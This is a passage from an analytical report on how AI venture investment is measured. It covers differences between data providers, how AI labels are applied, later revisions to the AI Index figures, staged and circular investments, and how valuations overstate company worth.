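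The reported AI shares differed far more than the totals. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) put the share at 64%, while *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) put it at 82.7%.

| Provider | Period in 2026 | Area | All venture funding | AI funding | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | First three quarters | United States | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion | 82.7% |
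| PitchBook | First half | United States | $412.7 billion | $355.9 billion | 86% |
| PitchBook (by subtraction) | Third quarter | United States | about $103 billion | about $71 billion | about 69% |
| CB Insights | First three quarters | World | $698.3 billion | $495.5 billion | 71% |
| CB Insights | Third quarter | World | $187.2 billion | $103.3 billion | 55% |
| Crunchbase | Third quarter | World | $159 billion | $102 billion | 64% |

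Most of the difference between 82.7% and 64% comes from the different periods they cover. Subtracting PitchBook's first-half figures from its nine-month figures gives an AI share of about 69% for the third quarter. This ignores any later changes to the first-half data, but it suggests that about 14 of the 19 percentage points come from comparing nine months with three. The other five come from comparing the United States with the world and from differences between the two providers' rules.

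The first quarter was exceptional because five companies received $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Huxiu identifies them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving taxi company Waymo and the data company Databricks, all of which count as AI companies. Without those five deals, AI's share of US venture funding over the nine months would have been about 72% instead of 82.7%.

For the third quarter alone, CB Insights and Crunchbase reported almost the same amount of AI funding worldwide, $103.3 billion and $102 billion. Their AI shares still differ by nine percentage points, because CB Insights recorded 18% more venture funding overall. Dividing CB Insights' AI figure by Crunchbase's total gives 65%, which is almost exactly Crunchbase's share. The whole difference therefore comes from the denominators. CB Insights' larger one includes a $2.2 billion investment in Liverpool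 FC, an English football club. The accounting firm KPMG's total for the quarter, reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), falls between the two. (It matches the AI Index's generative AI figure for 2025 only by coincidence.)

The nine-month totals are close partly by luck. CB Insights' total was $28 billion higher than Crunchbase's in the third quarter but about $9 billion lower in the first half.

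Different providers' figures are also easy to mix by accident. Huxiu combines PitchBook's US figure with Crunchbase's world figure when it describes $515.8 billion of the $679 billion as going to US companies, which implies a US share of 76%. Huxiu warns in its own notes that the two providers' figures are not interchangeable.

### A carmaker, data centers and a payment company

The AI Index ranked a round of about $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, an electric carmaker, as the largest private AI investment of 2022. Driver-assistance systems use machine learning, so the label has some basis, but a carmaker also has to pay for factories, batteries and dealers. Quid counted the entire round, which made up nearly a fifth of China's $13.4 billion total for the year. If GAC Aion had spent a tenth of the money on driving software, the AI part would have been about $250 million. The second-largest investment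 of 2022 was the erroneous record for Idience, a cancer-drug company.

A narrower definition could count only companies that would have no product without AI. It would include Waymo, which would have nothing to offer passengers without its automated driver, and exclude GAC Aion, which could still sell cars. Someone would have to examine each company, which is feasible for the 50 largest deals of a year but not for 5,000.

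Funding for data-center builders can also count as AI investment. CB Insights' ranking of AI deals for late 2025 includes rounds of $1.4 billion for Crusoe and $1.5 billion for Lambda, which both supply computing capacity. For the third quarter of 2026, Kommersant lists rounds of $3.9 billion for Crusoe, $2.4 billion for the data-center operator Nscale and $1.5 billion for the cloud company Fluidstack. If CB Insights labels all three companies as AI, these rounds make up nearly 8% of its AI total for that quarter.

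There is a good case for including chipmakers and data-center builders, because AI developers need their chips and buildings to train models. But a total that includes both builders and developers can count the same computing capacity twice, once when a company like Crusoe raises money to build a data center and again when an AI developer raises money to rent it. The builders' funding rounds help forecasters estimate how much capacity will exist, but forecasters should leave them out when estimating how much developers can spend.

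Crunchbase may treat some of these companies differently. It placed data infrastructure companies in a hardware sector, along with robotics, chip and quantum companies, according to *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025). That sector raised $16.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Any of these companies that Crunchbase did not also label as AI would be missing from its AI total.

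Older software companies are probably the hardest group to classify. PitchBook's report on the first half of 2026 lists 15 of the most valuable US start-ups, and 13 of them have the AI & ML tag. The 13 include Stripe (payments), Ramp (company cards and expense software), Rippling (personnel software) and Notion (a note-taking app), which all built their businesses on something other than AI and now offer AI features. Tags can also be inconsistent between competitors. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has the tag, but its rival Kalshi apparently doesn't. PitchBook counts only five AI companies among the seven that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter, and the other two are most likely Kalshi and the medical-device company MiRus.

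These tags apply to companies, not to individual rounds. If PitchBook adds the AI tag to a payment company in 2026, it must either count the company's earlier rounds, which raises AI investment in past years, or count only later rounds, which creates a jump in the series. In both cases the AI total changes without any new investment. In PitchBook's data, AI companies accounted for about one in ten US venture deals in 2015 and more than one in three in 2025. Some of that increase comes from new AI companies, some from existing companies that adopted AI, and some from wider use of the label, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

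The problem will probably get worse. A comment quoted in Fortune's *In 2025 so far, 40% of VC exit value stems from AI* (2025) describes AI as "becoming part of everything" and no longer a distinct subset of companies. If nearly every start-up uses AI, a broad AI total becomes a measure of venture capital in general. PitchBook's AI total is already close to that, with an 86% share for the first half of 2026, although a few giant rounds for actual AI developers account for much of it.

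### Companies that overstate their use of AI

Companies have a financial reason to seek the AI label. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures found that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more money per funding round than other software companies. It also reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was important to what the company offered. Outside databases had applied many of the labels, so the 40% doesn't measure dishonesty. The figure also predates ChatGPT. Companies can now add a genuine AI feature much more easily by building on another developer's model, so the share with no AI at all is probably lower today.

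Some cases involve alleged fraud. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that the app's supposedly automated purchases depended on human contractors in the Philippines. A venture database that classified Nate by the company's own description would have recorded an ordinary AI funding round.

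The SEC has also been looking for "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI can do or presenting plans as existing products. Ira Kotel, a lawyer at Dentons, says in the PitchBook-NVCA report that the SEC has mostly done this by sending letters that question companies' public filings, not by making new rules. The letters put pressure on companies that are listed or preparing to list, but a private start-up that publishes no such filings can describe itself to a database with much less scrutiny.

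Exaggeration affects counts of AI companies more than dollar totals. About half of AI investment by value comes from deals above $1 billion, and the largest go to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which clearly use AI. If MMC's 40% applied to all the remaining money, which is a pessimistic assumption, about a fifth of the total would have gone to companies with no important use of AI.

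## How much do the figures change after publication?

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) put private AI investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the 2021 figure at $145.4 billion, 55% higher. The largest yearly fall in AI investment since 2013 was about 22%, so a revision to an old figure can be larger than the change a forecaster is looking for.

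### Why past figures change

Databases record many deals late, especially first rounds. Young companies often raise money through convertible notes or SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). Investors pay immediately but receive their shares later, at a price that depends on the next round. Until the company announces that round, a database may have no record of the earlier investment.

Hathaway (2019), in *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, measured how much deal counts grow as late reports come in by comparing PitchBook's yearbooks for 2014 to 2018, each of which restates the counts for earlier years. One year after PitchBook first published a year's count, the number of angel and seed rounds had grown by 15–18% on average, early-stage rounds by 14% and later-stage rounds by 11%. In the following years the counts rose by only a few percent. Hathaway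 warns that these averages come from a small number of yearbooks. Dollar totals are probably revised less than deal counts because databases tend to miss small rounds.

The delay is longer for a company's first round. In *Hidden First Rounds* (2019), Hathaway compared PitchBook counts of US companies raising venture money for the first time, downloaded in August 2018 and October 2019. Between the two downloads, the counts for 2005–2012 rose by 0–1%, those for 2015 and 2016 by 10–15%, and the count for 2017 by more than 40%, even though the first download came eight months after that year ended. Hathaway had used the first download to report that first financings fell in 2017, but the second showed that they rose. A similar revision to the 2018 count, which looked flat in October 2019, would make 2018 a record year.

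Counts for a quarter that has just ended are even less complete. The venture capitalist Tunguz compared Crunchbase data from April 1 and October 10, 2020, and found that the number of seed rounds recorded had risen 68%, from 427 to 719.

The providers acknowledge the problem. Crunchbase warns that seed figures will rise, and PitchBook's *2025 Annual European Venture Report* charts an "estimated deal count" next to the recorded one. PitchBook reports that the European deal count fell by 20.6% in 2025. If that figure compares recorded counts, a typical first-year upward revision of 14% would reduce the fall to less than 10%.

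Past figures also rise when a provider adds companies to its list, because those companies' old funding rounds are added too. Stanford HAI says this is why the 2023 AI Index shows more investment for certain years than earlier editions did. Quid tracked over 6 million companies for the 2022 edition and over 8 million for the 2023 edition. The AI Index's minimum of $1.5 million per company can have a similar but smaller effect. If a start-up raised $1 million in 2021 and another $1 million in 2023, the second round puts it above the minimum, and the 2021 round may then be added to the data too.

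New AI tags can also add old funding rounds to the totals. Corrections can raise or lower a figure. For example, removing the $1.5 billion record for the drone company Uali would lower the 2022 total.

### News, noise and accidents

Economists who study official statistics distinguish revisions that add news from those that remove noise. Let *p* be the first published figure, *f* the final one, and *r* = *f* − *p* the revision.

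- A revision is news if *p* was the best possible forecast of *f* and the change comes from information that nobody had at the time. Such revisions average zero and are unrelated to *p*, so users cannot improve on the first figure.
- A revision removes noise if *p* was the true value plus a random measurement error. An unusually high *p* then probably contains a positive error, so *r* tends to be negative. Users can improve on the first figure by moving extreme values toward the average.

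Revisions to venture data don't fit either type well. Correcting the Uali record would remove noise, but late-recorded deals almost always push the figures up, so part of the revision is predictable. Adding about 15% to PitchBook's first count of seed rounds gives a better estimate. A longer company list or a new AI tag changes which companies the series covers, so the old and new figures may both be correct.

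A database's history can also change by accident. I/B/E/S is a database of stock analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of it downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records for the same past period differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name. The largest change came between the 2004 and 2005 downloads, when 92,244 records disappeared, about a fifth of the database. The owner, Thomson Financial, later told selected clients that it had made such changes inadvertently.

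Ljungqvist and colleagues report that these changes affected bold recommendations, meaning those far from the consensus, more often than others. The changes also altered research results. The average return on a stock in the three days around an upgrade was 2.30% in the 2004 download and 3.02% in the corrected 2007 data. The three well-known findings that the researchers retested generally kept their direction, but the size of the effects depended on the download.

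Errors in I/B/E/S went uncorrected for years, even though it covers listed companies and many academics used it. There is little reason to expect venture databases to be more stable. Stanford HAI publishes a new edition of the AI Index every year and the old ones are still available, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the figures change.

### Five editions of the AI Index

The table shows private AI investment worldwide in billions of dollars, with the change from the previous edition in brackets.

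| Edition | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46.0 | 93.5 | | | | |
| 2023 | 61.6 (+33.9%) | 125.4 (+34.0%) | 91.9 | | | |
| 2024 | 64.0 (+3.9%) | 132.4 (+5.6%) | 103.4 (+12.6%) | 96.0 | | |
| 2025 | 73.8 (+15.3%) | 145.4 (+9.9%) | 113.0 (+9.3%) | 104.3 (+8.7%) | 150.8 | |
| 2026 | 73.8 (0%) | 145.4 (0%) | 113.0 (0%) | 104.3 (0%) | 151.5 (+0.5%) | 344.7 |

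No figure in the table went down. First revisions have shrunk, from 34.0% for the 2021 figure to 0.5% for the 2024 figure.

The revisions matter most to people who collect headline figures. An analyst who noted the latest year's figure from each edition would have $93.5 billion for 2021, $91.9 billion for 2022 and $96.0 billion for 2023. AI investment would seem to have risen by 2.6% from 2021 to 2023, but the 2026 edition's figures show a 28% fall over the same period.

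| Change from the year before | In the edition that first covered the year | In the 2026 edition | From chained first figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +103% | +97% | – |
| 2022 | −26.7% | −22.3% | −1.8% |
| 2023 | −7.2% | −7.7% | +4.5% |
| 2024 | +44.5% | +45.2% | +57.1% |
| 2025 | +127.5% | +127.5% | +128.6% |

The chained series is wrong because it compares the first figure published for one year with the first figure published for an earlier year, which Quid has since revised. The chained ratio equals the ratio within one edition multiplied by the revision to the earlier year. For 2022, that is 0.733 × 1.340 = 0.982, so a 27% fall in investment appears as a 2% fall because the earlier year was revised up by 34%.

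Growth rates within an edition are much more stable. Investment roughly doubled from 2020 to 2021 in every edition, although the figures for both years rose by more than half between the 2022 and 2026 editions. When Quid revises two neighboring years, the growth rate between them changes only by about the difference between the two percentage revisions, so similar revisions hardly affect it.

For the same reason, comparisons between countries can change little when the figures are revised. In the 2022 edition, US investment in 2021 was 3.1 times China's. The 2023 edition gives the percentage by which investment fell from 2021 in each country, which implies revised 2021 figures of about $73 billion for the United States and $23 billion for China. Both are about a third or more above the original figures, but the ratio is almost the same, at 3.2.

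### Late deals or a longer list?

The age of the revised years helps identify the cause of a revision, because late-recorded deals mainly affect recent years, while a longer company list can affect all years. In the 2023 edition, the figures for 2020 and 2021 rose by almost exactly the same percentage. In the country totals, US investment for 2013–2020 as a whole also rose by about 33%. Late recording could explain part of the increase for 2019 and 2020, but probably not a rise of a third over the whole period. Hathaway found that even first financings, which are especially prone to late recording, rose by at most 15% for years that had ended well over a year before the first download. Most of the revision therefore probably came from additional companies or a broader AI label. Quid's list of companies had also grown by about a third, but this may be a coincidence, because most companies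 on it have nothing to do with AI.

The deal counts for 2021 point in the same direction:

| Size of round | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| $500 million – $1 billion | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| $100 million – $500 million | 235 | 277 | +42 |
| $50 million – $100 million | 194 | 277 | +83 |
| Under $50 million | 2,120 | 2,851 | +731 |
| Undisclosed | 395 | 598 | +203 |
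| Total | 2,959 | 4,020 | +1,061 |

The number of rounds below $100 million rose by 35%, and the number above $100 million rose by 18%. Small rounds were therefore more likely to be missing at first, but Quid also added dozens of large ones, which companies seldom keep secret for a year. The net increase was 858 rounds of known size and $31.8 billion, or $37 million per additional round. The average round in the 2022 edition was about the same size, so the additions were not just seed rounds that were reported late. Some of the increase in money may also come from Quid raising the amounts for rounds it already had.

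One funding round above $1 billion disappeared. Quid may have corrected the amount, moved the round to another year or removed the company's AI label, but Stanford HAI doesn't explain the change.

Counts of companies changed even more than dollar totals. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that the number of newly funded AI companies had fallen for a third year, to 746 in 2021. In 2023, it reported 1,669 for 2021 and 1,392 for 2022. Comparing the 2022 figure with the original 746 gives an 87% increase, while comparing it with 1,669 gives a 17% fall.

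The 2022 count of newly funded companies seems to have gone down after publication, from 1,392 to about 1,289. Stanford HAI reported 1,812 for 2023 and called this a 40.6% increase, which implies the lower figure for 2022. One possible reason for the change is that Quid found earlier funding rounds for some of the companies, so they no longer counted as newly funded in 2022.

Later revisions have had different causes. The changes in the 2024 edition fit late recording well, because the largest increase was for 2022, the most recent year revised. In the 2025 edition, the largest increase was for 2020, the oldest of the four revised years, which again suggests a longer company list or a broader label.

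Relabeling companies can change the count for a subcategory without changing the total. Stanford HAI counted 99 newly funded generative AI companies for 2023 in its 2024 edition and 179 in its 2025 edition. Its count of all newly funded AI companies for 2023 also rose by about 80 between the two editions. Either nearly every company that Quid added was a generative AI company, or Quid relabeled some existing entries as generative AI.

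Relabeling may also have affected dollar figures. The 2025 edition put generative AI investment in 2024 at $33.9 billion. In 2026, Stanford HAI reported that generative AI investment in 2025 was $170.9 billion, an increase of "over 200%". If the increase was between 200% and 300%, the revised figure for 2024 is between $43 billion and $57 billion, although total AI investment for that year changed by less than $1 billion. Dividing the two published figures would then overstate the growth as fivefold, when it was three- to fourfold.

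### A stable figure may be one that nobody has updated

The zeros in the 2026 edition don't prove that the data are complete. Quid says it constantly adds companies, so at least a few old rounds should appear every year. Yet the figures for 2020–2023 are identical to the last digit in the 2025 and 2026 editions, and the annual corporate investment totals for 2013–2018 have not changed since the 2023 edition. Most likely, Stanford HAI or Quid copied the old figures and recalculated only the later years.

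Even the 2024 figure may not have received a full update. Quid's count of deals for that year rose only 0.3% between editions, from 3,526 to 3,538. The counts for 2022 and 2023 rose by 13% and 9% in the equivalent revision, and PitchBook's first-year revisions were above 10% at every stage. Quid may have become much faster at finding deals, or it may have searched less thoroughly for old ones.

Updating the figures for only some years can create a break in the series within a single edition. The 2025 edition raised the figure for 2020 by 15% but left the figure for 2019 at $58.2 billion. As a result, it shows 27% growth from 2019 to 2020, compared with 10% in the 2024 edition. Part of the 27% probably comes from counting more companies in 2020 than in 2019. Forecasters who fit a trend through the whole series should test whether their results change when they start in 2020.

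### Takeovers that moved from 2021 to 2022

In its 2022 edition, Stanford HAI listed Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and NortonLifeLock's $8.0 billion purchase of Avast, a cybersecurity company, among the largest AI takeovers of 2021. The 2023 edition listed both among the largest takeovers of 2022. The buyers announced the deals in 2021 and completed them in 2022.

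The 2022 edition also lists Siemens's $17.2 billion purchase of Varian under 2021, the year it was completed, although Siemens had announced it in 2020. Quid was therefore already using completion dates for some takeovers in that edition. It probably files a pending takeover under its announcement date and moves it when the deal closes. If so, the latest year always includes some takeovers that will later move to the next year.

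The Nuance and Avast deals make up a third of the $83.4 billion in takeovers that the 2023 edition records for 2022. That edition shows takeover spending falling by 30% from 2021 to 2022, but the fall would have been 62% if Quid had left both deals in 2021. The 62% figure assumes that Quid removed the deals from 2021 when it added them to 2022, which cannot be confirmed from the published totals.

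These two deals affect the AI Index's figure for corporate investment, not its figure for private investment. Funding rounds usually close faster than takeovers, but they create the same problem when investors pay in installments, as SoftBank did with OpenAI. The payment date is more useful for forecasting what companies can spend, while the announcement date is better for studying what investors believed and when.

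### How to use figures that keep changing

Anyone who relies on investment data should save a copy of every edition, with its date and the definition of each series. Users of a live database such as PitchBook or Crunchbase should export their results and record the search terms, because the same search may return different deals a month later. Ljungqvist and colleagues could detect the changes to I/B/E/S only because they had old downloads to compare.

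Growth rates should come from a single edition, normally the latest. Readers of an article that reports a rise in AI investment should check that both figures come from the same edition. When a new edition comes out, readers should check the figures for the oldest years first. If those have risen as much as the figures for recent years, the provider has probably changed its company list or its AI label, and all older charts need replacing.

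A fair test of whether investment data would have predicted AI progress has to use the edition available on the date of each forecast, rather than the latest one. A forecaster working in mid-2022 had a figure of $93.5 billion for 2021. That figure was later revised to $145.4 billion, and the 55% difference can change a forecast considerably.

Forecasters should always treat the latest year's figures as provisional. It is safer to wait at least a year, and preferably two, before drawing conclusions about a trend in the number of seed rounds or new companies. Waiting can make a study harder to publish. Hathaway describes an editor at a major news outlet who rejected a study covering more than a dozen years because it left out the most recent one. Dollar totals usually need less caution, since a few large and well-publicized rounds dominate them. However, the first revisions in the AI Index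 have ranged from 0.5% to 34%, which varies too much for a standard correction. The $344.7 billion for 2025 will probably rise by a few percent, but it could fall if Quid moves part of a large commitment to the year in which investors paid it.

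## How much of the reported money is spent on advancing AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12.4 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI. That is less than 4% of the $344.7 billion of private AI investment in the AI Index, although the funding rounds the two companies announced that year would make up about a fifth of the total if Quid counted them in full. The true share spent on advancing AI is higher, because this comparison leaves out researchers' pay and all research at other companies. But much of the money went to companies that don't develop advanced models, and some of the rest was unspent or had not yet been received.

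### From the headline to the bank account

Investors rarely pay for a giant round all at once. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced OpenAI's $40 billion round in spring 2025, it said investors would pay $10 billion in April and $30 billion in December. The total would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured, and SoftBank completed its payments in December. For most of 2025, however, OpenAI had received only about a quarter of the announced sum. The $22.5 billion that CB Insights listed in late 2025 was SoftBank's part of the second payment.

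OpenAI's next round was three times as large, at $122 billion on a valuation of $852 billion, according to the reference site youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion of that, but the companies' February 2026 announcement said it would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Amazon also pledged a further $25 billion to Anthropic and paid $5 billion of it upfront, according to the investment site inter.capital.

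| Deal | Headline | First payment | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's round of March 2025 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion in December, two thirds of it conditional on restructuring |
| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic, November 2025 | $15 billion | Undisclosed | Both companies promised "up to" a maximum |
| Amazon's part of OpenAI's 2026 round | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion, subject to conditions |
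| Amazon's 2026 pledge to Anthropic | $25 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion later |

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much announced money had arrived. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a US company files with the SEC before listing on the stock market. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion to date, including $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026. That leaves about $30 billion for all earlier years. But Anthropic's announced rounds for 2025 add up to $31.5 billion: $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September, both listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon's earlier $8.0 billion in convertible notes brings the total to $39.5 billion.

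Anthropic may define "raised" differently from the databases, but it is more likely that Microsoft and Nvidia had not paid all of their $15 billion by the end of the year. PitchBook-NVCA still ranked their investment as the largest US round of that quarter.

Some investors pay partly in cloud credits, which let a company use the investor's servers up to a certain value. Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took this form and that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the total. As of September 2025, Microsoft had funded $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, according to its accounts. Credits can be spent on training, so they fit the argument that money buys compute. But OpenAI can't use them to hire researchers or to buy compute from a cheaper supplier, and Microsoft spends less than $1 billion to provide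 credits worth $1 billion at list price.

In other deals, existing shareholders sell their own shares and the company receives nothing. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion, and kept the money. A database that records such a sale as a funding round counts the $6.6 billion as AI investment, although none of it goes to OpenAI's research budget. A stock-market listing can include both new shares and shares sold by existing owners. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers both, and states that the company will receive no proceeds from the existing owners' shares.

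### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing power or chips to the developers they invest in. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarizes Reuters' reports on Anthropic's draft prospectus, which listed commitments to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft over seven to ten years. Each sum is several times what that supplier promised to invest in Anthropic.

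Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer:

1. The developer issues new shares, and a venture database adds $5 billion to AI investment.
2. The developer spends the $5 billion on renting servers from the same cloud company, which records it as revenue.
3. The cloud company uses the revenue to build a data center and reports $5 billion of capital expenditure.

An analyst who adds AI investment to capital expenditure counts $10 billion, but only one $5 billion data center exists. The same double counting occurs if the first $5 billion comes from a venture fund, because the developer still spends it on rent. If the cloud company buys its chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia invests the proceeds in another AI developer, the same $5 billion enters the venture database a second time.

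The developer does get computing power from these deals, but they weaken the argument that a large round reveals what well-informed investors believe. Unlike a venture fund, a supplier that pays too much for its shares gets some of the money back as sales, so it may agree to a price that nobody else would pay. Promised investments also change. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to the 2026 round.

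Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's capital expenditure for the first half of 2026 at $482 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts its compute bill for the same six months at $8.9 billion. Almost all of that compute spending pays for equipment that another company has reported, or will report, as capital expenditure.

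### What the databases leave out

Google pays for its Gemini models mostly out of its profits from advertising and other products. It doesn't sell shares to private investors to fund them, so the cost of developing Gemini never appears in a venture database. The same is true of Meta's models and of those that Microsoft and Amazon develop themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the world's leading AI developers, and venture databases omit what two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta, spend on developing models. Anyone relying on these databases would see no investment behind a breakthrough at either.

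Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. They spent about a fifth more on long-lived assets than all private investors worldwide put into AI companies, by the AI Index's count. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave an estimate of nearly $700 billion for the large cloud companies' 2026 spending. By October, the four companies' own plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

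These figures have an advantage over venture data because listed companies publish them every quarter and auditors check the annual accounts. They are also easier to forecast. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected total capital expenditure of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an actual figure of $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. The error was below 1%, although this was not a hard test because the quarter was already under way in February.

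Capital expenditure has the opposite problem to private investment because it includes far too much. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Axios notes that some of the cloud companies' spending goes toward future capacity and maintaining existing systems. Even the AI servers are mostly used for something other than developing leading models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and services together used only somewhere above 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that most of the global total probably went to users other than the leading developers.

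Adding the AI Index's private total to the four companies' capital expenditure gives $755 billion for 2025. Little of that sum was counted twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic paid only about $24 billion for compute that year, but the double counting will grow as they spend the money they have raised. Forecasters should use capital expenditure alone to estimate how much capacity will exist, and a developer's accounts to estimate what that developer can afford.

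Most AI totals also omit debt. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed about $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip designer Broadcom, and Dina reports that Broadcom sought $60 billion in loans to pay for the chips. That $60 billion is nearly as much as Anthropic's largest funding round, but a database that counts only equity deals would omit it. These totals leave out Chinese state funds as well.

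### How a few rounds move the totals

Stanford HAI reports that 28 of the 5,505 private AI deals in Quid's 2025 data, or about one in 200, exceeded $1 billion. If Quid counted OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $15 billion and $13 billion rounds in full, those three deals made up 20% of the year's total, and excluding them lowers the average deal from $66.5 million to about $53 million.

The effect on a single quarter is larger. CB Insights' worldwide totals for all venture funding fell by 35% from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, partly because of when very large rounds closed. OpenAI's $122 billion round closed in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May.

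| Quarter of 2026 | Venture funding worldwide | Round removed | Funding without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $286 billion | OpenAI, $122 billion | $164 billion |
| Second (by subtraction) | about $225 billion | Anthropic, $65 billion | about $160 billion |
| Third | $187 billion | None | $187 billion |

Without these two rounds, funding rose by 14% between the first and third quarters. This comparison somewhat favors the third quarter, which still includes its own largest round, but removing that round would turn the rise back into a fall only if it exceeded $23 billion. The calculation also assumes that CB Insights recorded each round in full on the date it closed. If it had recorded OpenAI's round as the money arrived, the first-quarter total would have been lower and later totals higher.

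A quarterly AI total mostly reflects when two or three companies signed their funding deals. Four-quarter totals are better, but they can still jump when one developer raises money twice in a year. Forecasters should examine the largest rounds individually and track the total of the remaining deals as a separate series.

### Why valuations are a worse guide than amounts raised

A post-money valuation treats all shares as equally valuable, although the newest ones usually carry extra rights, such as getting their money back first.

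Suppose a company with 90 million ordinary shares sells 10 million new shares at $10 each, raising $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. If the company is later sold, the new investors can either take back their $100 million before anyone else is paid or take 10% of the sale price, whichever is more. The company is equally likely to sell for $1.4 billion or $60 million. The new investors would get $140 million in the first case and the whole $60 million in the second. Their average is $100 million, so they paid a fair price. But the company is worth only $730 million on average, so the post-money valuation is 37% too high, and the ordinary shares are worth $7 each instead of $10.

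In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev applied this logic to the real contracts of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of shares from legal filings, then simulated how a company's value might develop until a sale, listing or failure, and what each class would receive. They used this model to find the company value at which the newest shares are worth what investors paid for them, and added up the value of all classes.

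Reported valuations were 48% above this fair value on average, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Almost half of the sample, 65 companies, had a fair value below $1 billion. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as how much company values fluctuate, and the sample predates the current AI developers. But the finding that reported valuations exceed fair value is hard to dispute. The size of the error varies from company to company, so no standard discount can correct it. A rise in valuation may mean that investors have become more confident, or that they negotiated better protection.

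Amounts raised are an imperfect measure, but they do limit what a company can spend, whereas valuations can rise without any money changing hands. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in the spring of 2026. According to figures Parekh takes from the S-1, the company's quarterly spending on compute rose about sixfold, from $0.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

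Valuations can also distort a company's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic's convertible notes had become more valuable, which accounting rules treat as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million. The net loss was about nine times what Anthropic spent on compute in those six months, so it doesn't indicate how much the company spent on AI.

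### How AI developers divide their spending

Epoch AI has estimated how several developers spend their money. Its estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai are based on documents the companies published when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Its estimates for Anthropic, which it calls "somewhat speculative", rely on press reports about the company's internal figures.

| Developer and period | Total expenses | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Staff and everything else |
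|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's cost of serving users from a reported gross margin of 40%. At that margin, the direct costs of the service are 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The estimate counts all direct costs as compute, although they probably include items such as customer support. It may also leave out the cost of serving free users, if Anthropic books that elsewhere.

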